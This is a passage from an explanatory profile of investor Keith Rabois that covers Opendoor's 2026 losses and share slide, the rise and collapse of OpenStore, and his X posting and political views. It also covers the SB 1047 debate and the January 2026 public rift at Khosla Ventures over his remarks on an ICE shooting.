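Opendoor was buying four times as many houses as a year earlier but selling only 6 percent more. Some gap is normal when an iBuyer starts buying again, because repairs and resale take months. It is more worrying that the share of houses on the market for more than 120 days doubled in a single quarter, from 9 to 18 percent, because every extra month adds to the holding cost.

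Share-based pay of $96 million and a $53 million write-down of houses that Opendoor still owned account for $149 million of the $218 million loss. Without these charges, the loss would have been $69 million, smaller than the year before, which gives some support to the argument that the underlying business had improved. But both charges could recur, though 24/7 Wall St. describes them as one-time. Management expects about $90 million more in share-based pay in the following quarter. The write-down reflects the main risk of being an iBuyer, which is that houses turn out to be worth less than the company had counted on. It also explains the fall in gross margin, which would otherwise have been nearly 9 percent.

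Management blamed a slow housing market. It also reported some good news, including a 57 percent fall in marketing expense per home acquired and a more than fourfold rise in mortgage lending from one quarter to the next, but did not indicate that the mortgage business was large yet. 24/7 Wall St. saw the mismatch between buying and selling as the deeper concern.

Both explanations are partly right, but the slow market is a weak excuse for the size of the inventory. Management chose how many houses to buy, and a slow market is a reason to buy fewer. Nejatian had also been chief executive for a year, so management could no longer blame how Opendoor was run before him.

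Opendoor's missed profit target is also awkward. In November 2025 management aimed for adjusted net income to break even by the end of 2026 "on a twelve-month go-forward basis," and by early 2026 it was promising a positive figure. Opendoor fell behind even though adjusted net income leaves out some costs, including share-based pay, and the "go-forward" test uses profit expected over the next twelve months, not profit already earned.

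"You no longer have to take my word for it," Nejatian wrote in the results that Opendoor (2026) published in August 2026, arguing that the company would make a profit if it kept performing as it had in the second quarter. Opendoor had met all four of its own goals for that quarter, but revenue was down 43.7 percent from a year earlier, and StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026) put free cash flow at minus $723 million. Most of that cash had presumably gone into houses, so recovering it depended on selling them at good prices. Three months later management conceded that it was behind schedule.

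Opendoor's shares fell 22 percent the day after the third-quarter report. They had ended 2025 at $5.83 and touched $1.09 on 16 November 2026, down 81 percent, according to Liverance's *Opendoor Director Dana Hamilton Just Cast a Vote of Confidence* (2026). Hamilton, a board member with long experience in real estate, bought 200,000 shares around that date for about $242,000. The purchase signaled confidence, but it was small for a company losing more than $2 million a day. On 23 November the price was about $1.26, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies Drops 12% With No News to Explain the Slide* (2026). Nasdaq can remove a company whose shares stay below $1, so Opendoor may again risk delisting, as it did in 2025.

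Investors who bought Opendoor shares when Rabois became chairman have lost most of their money, but the company was still worth over $1 billion, well above its value in the early summer of 2025. Part of that increase comes from new shares it has sold since then.

### OpenStore

Rabois founded OpenStore after moving his work to Miami, where he was investing for Founders Fund. Jack Abraham, who runs the startup investor Atomic, approached him with the idea, and they launched the company three months later, in March 2021, according to Contrary Research. The recruitment site Hired lists three more founders: Michael Rubenstein, Matt Lanter and Jeremy Woods.

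OpenStore was an e-commerce aggregator, a company that buys many small online shops and runs them together. Most aggregators bought businesses that sold through Amazon, but OpenStore bought shops that used Shopify. Its pitch to owners was that most of them could not find a buyer when they wanted to move on and had to close. An owner applied online and gave OpenStore access to the shop's Shopify account. OpenStore's software used the shop's records to produce an offer by the next business day, and the sale could close within a week. The Hustle's *OpenStore is rolling up the rebels* noted that this speed also helped OpenStore avoid bidding wars.

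Unlike a house, a small shop may lose value when its owner leaves, because it may depend heavily on the founder's taste and energy. Suppose OpenStore paid $200,000 for a shop that earned $100,000 a year. It would recover its money in two years if the profit held up, but in four if the profit halved after the founder left.

To benefit from scale, OpenStore had central teams take over marketing, purchasing and customer support for all its shops. It could also negotiate discounts on shipping and supplies for the whole group. But dozens of unrelated shops still need their own products, stock and customers, which limits how much they can share.

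Investors liked OpenStore at first. It raised $30 million at a valuation of about $250 million in the summer of 2021, and $75 million at $750 million that November. Rabois's former employer, Khosla Ventures, and his employer at the time, Founders Fund, both invested in the November round, as did General Catalyst. His two employers knew him well but were hardly neutral judges of his company's value.

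OpenStore's later peak valuation of $970 million is well supported. *OpenStore bags new funding as valuation soars to $970M*, a blog post, takes the figure from a TechCrunch report of a $32 million round and questions why such a valuable company needed to raise so little. Jain (2025), in *This E-Commerce Startup Slashed Its Valuation From $1 Billion To $50 Million*, cites Bloomberg for a 95 percent cut to $50 million, which closely matches a fall from $970 million.

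The aggregator industry had slumped in the meantime. Aggregators raised more than $9 billion in 2021, when the pandemic had pushed shoppers online. Many of the shops they bought were probably selling more than ever before, so prices based on that year's sales would be too high once sales returned to normal.

OpenStore tried other ways to make money, including OpenStore Drive, a service that ran shops for their owners. In August 2024 it laid off staff, and that October it began selling OpenDesk, an AI customer-service tool it had built for its own brands, which then numbered about 51, according to Modern Retail's *After layoffs, Shopify aggregator OpenStore launches an AI customer service tool* (2024).

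In 2025 OpenStore gave up on its original idea. PYMNTS's *OpenStore Shifts Focus From Shopify Aggregator to Menswear Brand* reports that the company was closing more than 40 shops, selling off their stock and keeping only Jack Archer, a menswear brand. By July it was raising $15 million at a $50 million valuation, with Rabois and Atomic among the investors. That valuation was less than half of the $137 million OpenStore had raised in its three earlier rounds.

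Rabois was more involved in OpenStore than he had been in Opendoor's early years. Contrary Research names him as OpenStore's chief executive in its account of the launch, although that may be the title he held when the profile appeared rather than at the launch. If he ran the company from the start, he did so while also working as an investor. It is unclear when he gave up the role. In a July 2025 report, Jain calls him a co-founder and existing investor, which suggests but does not confirm that someone else was running the company by then.

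## Posting on X

When Rabois promoted Opendoor on X in 2025, he had been posting there for more than a decade, starting when the site was called Twitter. He describes himself on his account, @rabois, as "entrepreneur, investor, contrarian" and had about 440,000 followers in June 2026. Some of them never see his posts, and others follow him because they disagree with him or own Opendoor shares.

An automated count of 200 of his posts put venture deals, AI startups and Trump-era politics at roughly a quarter each. Each share could easily be off by six percentage points even if the posts were a random sample, and they probably weren't. Such tools usually collect the latest posts, and someone who posts as much as Rabois can write 200 in a few weeks, so a big news story in those weeks would distort the result. The categories also overlap, since a post about an AI startup raising money fits two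 of them. The count shows little more than that he writes a lot about both business and politics.

### What the account does for an investor

A venture investor needs to reach only a few of the right people. If one follower in 10,000 went on to start a company worth backing, Rabois's account would reach 44 such founders, about as many companies as he thinks a fund should hold. His posts also show founders what he is like before they meet him. In the *Uncapped* interview, he and Khosla argued that ambitious founders appreciate clear and direct communication, and that directness saves as much trouble on Twitter as in meetings.

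It is hard to tell how many investments the account has brought him. His best-known ones came mainly through people he had already worked with. He did not need Twitter to get a meeting with DoorDash's founders, for example. In Newcomer Podcast's *Keith Rabois and Eric Newcomer's Heated Conversation on Tech, Trump, and Tariffs* (2026), he said that one of them, Tony Xu, had been his intern at Square. When another, Evan Moore, pitched the idea, Rabois thought of it as an "I'm hungry" button on a phone and saw at once that people would press it.

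The account may do more to keep relationships going. Rabois calls missing the first round of Rippling, the payroll software company, the biggest regret of his career. Its founder, Parker Conrad, wanted a slightly higher price than Rabois had offered, and Rabois's firm would not raise its offer. Rabois says he still has nightmares about it almost every day. He has posted about them, and Conrad replied to one of the posts. A post like that takes little effort and flatters a founder in front of a large audience.

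He also promotes companies he has invested in, sometimes at a competitor's expense. When Capital One was buying Brex, Ramp's older rival, Rabois said on the Newcomer Podcast that the future was now "Ramp or nothing," because no large bank had led financial technology since the 1960s. He also said he would be disappointed if Ramp did not become worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The host, Eric Newcomer, called Rabois "very biased" as an early investor in Ramp, and suggested that Ramp's backers had celebrated Brex's sale too much for people who claim to admire founders. Rabois replied that the sale was good for Brex's founders and probably for most of its employees, but that he didn't really care about Brex.

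In an older example, from 2014, PayPal attacked Apple's new Apple Pay service on social media. One ad said that people wanted their money "safer than our selfies," a reference to the recent theft of private photos from Apple's iCloud. According to Business Insider's *Early PayPal Executive Bashes PayPal's New Ads Against Apple Pay*, Rabois criticized the ads on Twitter as scare tactics and also criticized eBay, which then owned PayPal. The article presented him as a member of the PayPal Mafia, which made the criticism sound like an internal dispute. But he was by then a partner at Khosla Ventures, which owned stakes in two of PayPal's competitors, Square and Stripe, so he stood to gain if PayPal looked bad, though he may well have been right about the ads.

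Rabois also uses the account to spread his views on hiring and management, often in formulas short enough for a post. His best known is "barrels and ammunition." A barrel is a person who can take a project from an idea to a finished result, and ammunition is everyone who helps. A company can safely pursue only as many projects at once as it has barrels, however much ammunition it hires. One with three barrels that tries ten projects may fail at all of them. His remark that Opendoor needed no more than 200 employees reflects similar thinking. The formula doesn't include a way to recognize a barrel or to work out how much ammunition each one needs.

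### Politics and policy

Rabois was interested in politics before he worked in technology. He advised Dan Quayle's presidential campaign in 1999, and the next year he joined Voter.com, a startup that tried to combine politics with the internet but failed. He explained on the Newcomer Podcast that most Americans say they are not interested in politics, but many care a lot about one or two issues, such as taxes or abortion. Voter.com planned to send each person material on those issues alone, an idea Rabois still thinks was sound. But the company had built its business on the assumption that funding would stay easy to get, and when the market fell in 2000, its 19-year-old chief executive was unwilling to make the deep changes needed to save it.

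In 2013, FWD.us listed Rabois as a major contributor. Technology executives had set up the lobbying group to push for immigration reform. By 2024 he supported Trump, and that September he hosted a fundraiser with Trump's running mate, JD Vance.

After the 2024 election, some investors went to Mar-a-Lago to get close to Trump, and David Sacks, another PayPal veteran, became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. Rabois told Schwartz (2024), in *As crypto comes roaring back*, that he planned just to keep posting his policy recommendations on X. "I have a day job," he said. That undersells his connections, since he has also raised money for Vice President JD Vance. Newcomer, who interviewed Rabois in February 2026, reported that he had recently been spending time with Vance.

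His policy opinions can overlap with his investments. Schwartz wrote the article after Khosla Ventures and Founders Fund invested $10 million in Lava, which lends dollars to people who own Bitcoin and don't want to sell it. Rabois said in the same interview that fear of the Securities and Exchange Commission under its chair, Gary Gensler, had probably kept talented people out of crypto, and that this would change quickly. His forecast was reasonable with a new administration on its way, but it would also benefit Lava if it came true. He then invited founders with other crypto ideas to pitch him.

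### AI and its regulation

Rabois talks about AI in public mostly as a business. On the Newcomer Podcast, he said he does not seek out AI companies, although they make up most of his recent investments. He asks what a product does for its customers and whether the company can keep its advantage as the big AI labs improve. One of his examples was Rogo, a company he backed whose software helps investment bankers prepare presentations. When Newcomer asked what would stop OpenAI or Anthropic from doing the same, Rabois pointed to the details of how bankers work and to financial data that Rogo is allowed to use but the owners will not give to the labs.

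The press has rarely reported his opinions on AI safety laws, so they are much harder to document than his opinions on immigration. Other investors were prominent in the biggest fight over such a law, California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, if their models cost over $100 million to train. According to Fortune (2024), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup program Y Combinator opposed it, while the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things." EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, part of which focuses strongly on the danger that AI could wipe out humanity.

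Tan had a point about some of the supporters' funding, but the coalition also included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, described the union's letter as mainly about protecting its members' voices and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Rabois's position on the bill can't be inferred from those of investors like Tan. He did have a financial interest in the outcome, since the bill would have applied to OpenAI, in which his firm is a large investor. Most of the startups he backs build on other companies' models, so the bill would not have directly bound them, but it could have affected them by raising the price of those models or delaying their release.

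### The dispute of January 2026

On Saturday, 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old American intensive-care nurse at a veterans' hospital. Agents had already killed another US citizen, Renee Good, in Minnesota that month. The Trump administration defended the agents who shot Pretti, but video evidence contradicted its account, according to Reuters' *Rift at influential Silicon Valley venture firm shows tech's divide over ICE* (2026).

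Rabois posted about it the same day, in reply to the political commentator Richard Hanania, who had asked on X whether federal agents or illegal immigrants had shot more people in Minneapolis over the last few months. According to New India Abroad, Rabois answered that "no law enforcement has shot an innocent person," and added that "illegals" committed violent crimes daily. He defended this in further posts. POCIT's *Billionaire VC Vinod Khosla Distances His Firm From Exec's Pro-ICE Remarks* (2026) reports that he suggested Pretti had been committing a felony and argued that the Constitution does not protect interference with law enforcement.

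Ethan Choi, another partner, was the first person at Khosla Ventures to object publicly. He wrote that Rabois "doesn't represent everyone's views here," and certainly not his own. He called what had happened "plain wrong" and said he did not know how anyone could see it differently.

Vinod Khosla then wrote that he agreed with Choi. He called the agents "macho ICE [Immigration and Customs Enforcement] vigilantes" and blamed an administration that he said had no conscience. He called the video sickening and accused the authorities of inventing facts. He added that humanity should transcend politics.

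Choi said that Rabois did not speak for everyone at the firm, and the passages of Khosla's post quoted in news reports attack the agents and the government without naming Rabois. POCIT took this to mean that Rabois's posts did not reflect the firm's position, which is a fair reading but goes further than what either man said. Neither man was reported to have asked Rabois to delete anything or to leave.

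Founders of venture firms rarely oppose a senior colleague so openly. Technology executives had kept largely quiet about Trump's policies for a year, which Reuters attributed to fear of government retaliation, but that was starting to change. Senior scientists at Google and Microsoft praised Pretti, and more than 450 technology employees signed a letter asking their chief executives to press the White House to withdraw ICE from American cities. Choi and Khosla may simply have been saying what they thought, but their firm competes for founders, so it also had a business reason to make the disagreement public.

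Khosla and Rabois's joint interview on *Uncapped* had appeared three days before the shooting. They said that they seldom disagreed sharply and that both were so direct that nobody at the firm had to guess what they thought. They were talking about investing, but both were proud of being as blunt on Twitter as in meetings, so they were unlikely to keep a political disagreement private.

Public attention soon moved to a separate quarrel, in which Khosla accused Elon Musk of promoting a racist agenda and Musk responded with personal insults. Rabois kept talking about politics. In a Newcomer Podcast episode released on 12 February, he and Newcomer argued over a recent incident involving law enforcement and obstruction, apparently the Pretti shooting. Newcomer, who calls himself a liberal, said he respected Rabois as an investor but found his tweeting "insufferable." Rabois answered that he also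 worked with colleagues who disagreed with him, and that his job was to find the next great founders, not to engage in politics.

He kept that job. In April 2026, Khosla Ventures led the large investment in Factory that put Rabois on the company's board, and in October the Khosla Ventures home page still featured a video of him with Eric Glyman, a founder of Ramp. The visible consequences were therefore a public rebuke from the head of his firm and several days of bad press. Any lost business would be much harder to see, because founders who dislike his politics can pitch to another investor without telling him why. Other founders may like him better for the posts, but they have no more reason to tell him.
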